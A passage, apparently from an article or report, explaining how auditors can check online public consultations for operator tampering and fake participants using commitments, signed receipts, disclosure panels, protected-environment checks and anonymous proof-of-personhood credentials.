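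The operator should commit to its model and predictions before the auditor asks new questions. It should also publish commitments to new votes about every hour during the consultation, so that it can't add backdated votes later. The auditor can then check that the committed predictions and votes add up to the figures in the consultation report.

Commitments also let the auditor draw a fair sample. After the operator commits to the full data, the operator and the auditor each commit to a secret number. They then reveal both numbers, and the sum determines which records the auditor gets. Neither side can bias the sample if the other chose its number at random. An operator that dislikes the result could refuse to open its commitment, so the rules should count a refusal as a failed audit.

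However, a commitment doesn't guarantee that the original data was accurate. If the operator changed votes as they arrived, or fake participants cast votes, every later check will still pass.

Receipts partly close this gap. After voting, each participant receives a short code, which is the commitment to their votes, signed digitally by the operator. When the consultation closes, the operator publishes the full list of codes, and anyone whose code is missing can prove it with the signed receipt. The participant's device should check that the code matches the votes and choose the random number used to make it. If the operator chose the number, it could give two people with the same votes the same code and use the spare entry for an invented participant.

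Receipts can reveal deletions even if few people check them. Suppose an operator deletes the records of the 21 people in the subgroup of 60 whose votes the model got wrong. If one participant in 20 checks, the chance that at least one of the 21 notices is 66 percent. If the operator deletes 60 people's records, the chance is 95 percent. But older or less engaged participants may be less likely to check, and an operator could target their records.

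Fake participants also get valid receipts, so auditors can't use receipts to detect them. Receipts also create a new risk in workplaces, where a manager could demand that employees open their receipts to show how they voted. Employees could protect themselves by deleting the random number after checking their receipts, because they could then no longer prove what the code contained.

### A panel that agrees to be checked

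An auditor can recruit people who agree in advance to disclose their votes. They join the consultation like everyone else, keep their own record of their answers, and let the auditor see the operator's record of their votes and its predictions. The auditor's comparison is private, so it needs no added noise and the detection limit doesn't apply to it.

A panel is good at catching widespread tampering. If an operator has changed or deleted the votes of 1 percent of participants at random, a panel of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The panel also provides an estimate of the model's error rate from a sample the operator didn't choose. With 300 members and an error rate of 20 percent, the standard error of that estimate is 2.3 percentage points.

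Small groups need to be recruited separately, because a subgroup that makes up 2 percent of the consultation would have only six members on such a panel. People willing to disclose their politics may be easier or harder to predict than others. The operator must not be able to recognise panel members, for example by a special sign-up link, or it could process their votes correctly and tamper with everyone else's.

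Auditors can't use a panel to directly detect fake participants outside it. If 40 percent of the panel support the car ban but the platform reports 70 percent support, the gap could come from fake participants, but it could also come from a campaign that brought in many real supporters.

### Checks inside the protected environment

A program can search the raw records for suspicious patterns even if the auditor never sees those records. A consultation of 3,000 people has about 4.5 million pairs of rows, which a computer can easily compare. The program can also examine exact voting times that the operator has left out of the public file.

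Deciding what the program may report is harder. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) calls finding unusual records and protecting privacy "intrinsically conflicting tasks", and proposes publishing noisy counts of unusual records instead of identifying them. The detection limit applies to those counts, but not to a confidential alert sent to the custodian's staff, who can open the suspicious rows and look for an innocent explanation, such as one person with two devices. For consultations where a few dozen fakes could matter, it is worth authorizing someone to do this.

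The staff can then remove confirmed fake accounts before anyone calculates the error rates. Publishing exact figures from before and after the removal would expose how the removed accounts voted, which is a problem if one of them belonged to a real person. Automatic removal needs extra noise, because one participant's votes could cause the program to remove several similar rows.

These checks find only patterns that someone thought to look for. AI personas with varied opinions and believable pauses could pass all of them, and so could fake participants created by an operator that knows the rules. The operator could also delete the voting times before loading the data, so the custodian should specify which fields it needs before the consultation opens.

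### One account per person, without a name

The most direct defence against fake participants is to require proof that each account belongs to a different person. An issuer, such as a library or a government office, checks each person once and puts a digital credential on their phone. When the person joins a consultation, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one. It also calculates a number from the credential and the name of the consultation. A second account from the same credential would produce the same number, so the platform could reject that account. The credential would produce a different number in another consultation, so nobody could use the numbers to link a person's opinions across the two.

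This would also protect an audit against an operator that invents participants, but it makes joining harder. Polis's designers chose ease of access over identification. People without documents or a suitable phone may drop out, and they may belong to the groups for which predictions most need checking.

Proof of personhood doesn't guarantee that people vote independently, because real people can sell or lend their credentials or follow a campaign's instructions. *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (2026) simulated a debate in which every participant was authenticated and voted sincerely. Participants could still manipulate the links between arguments that controlled which arguments others saw, and those who acted early had an advantage that authentication didn't remove. The participants and arguments were artificial, but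 a platform that chooses which statements to show next could have a similar weakness.

The issuer also has to be trustworthy, because it could create credentials for people who don't exist. A council should not issue the credentials for its own consultation, and the issuer should publish how many it has issued so that auditors can compare the number with the local population.
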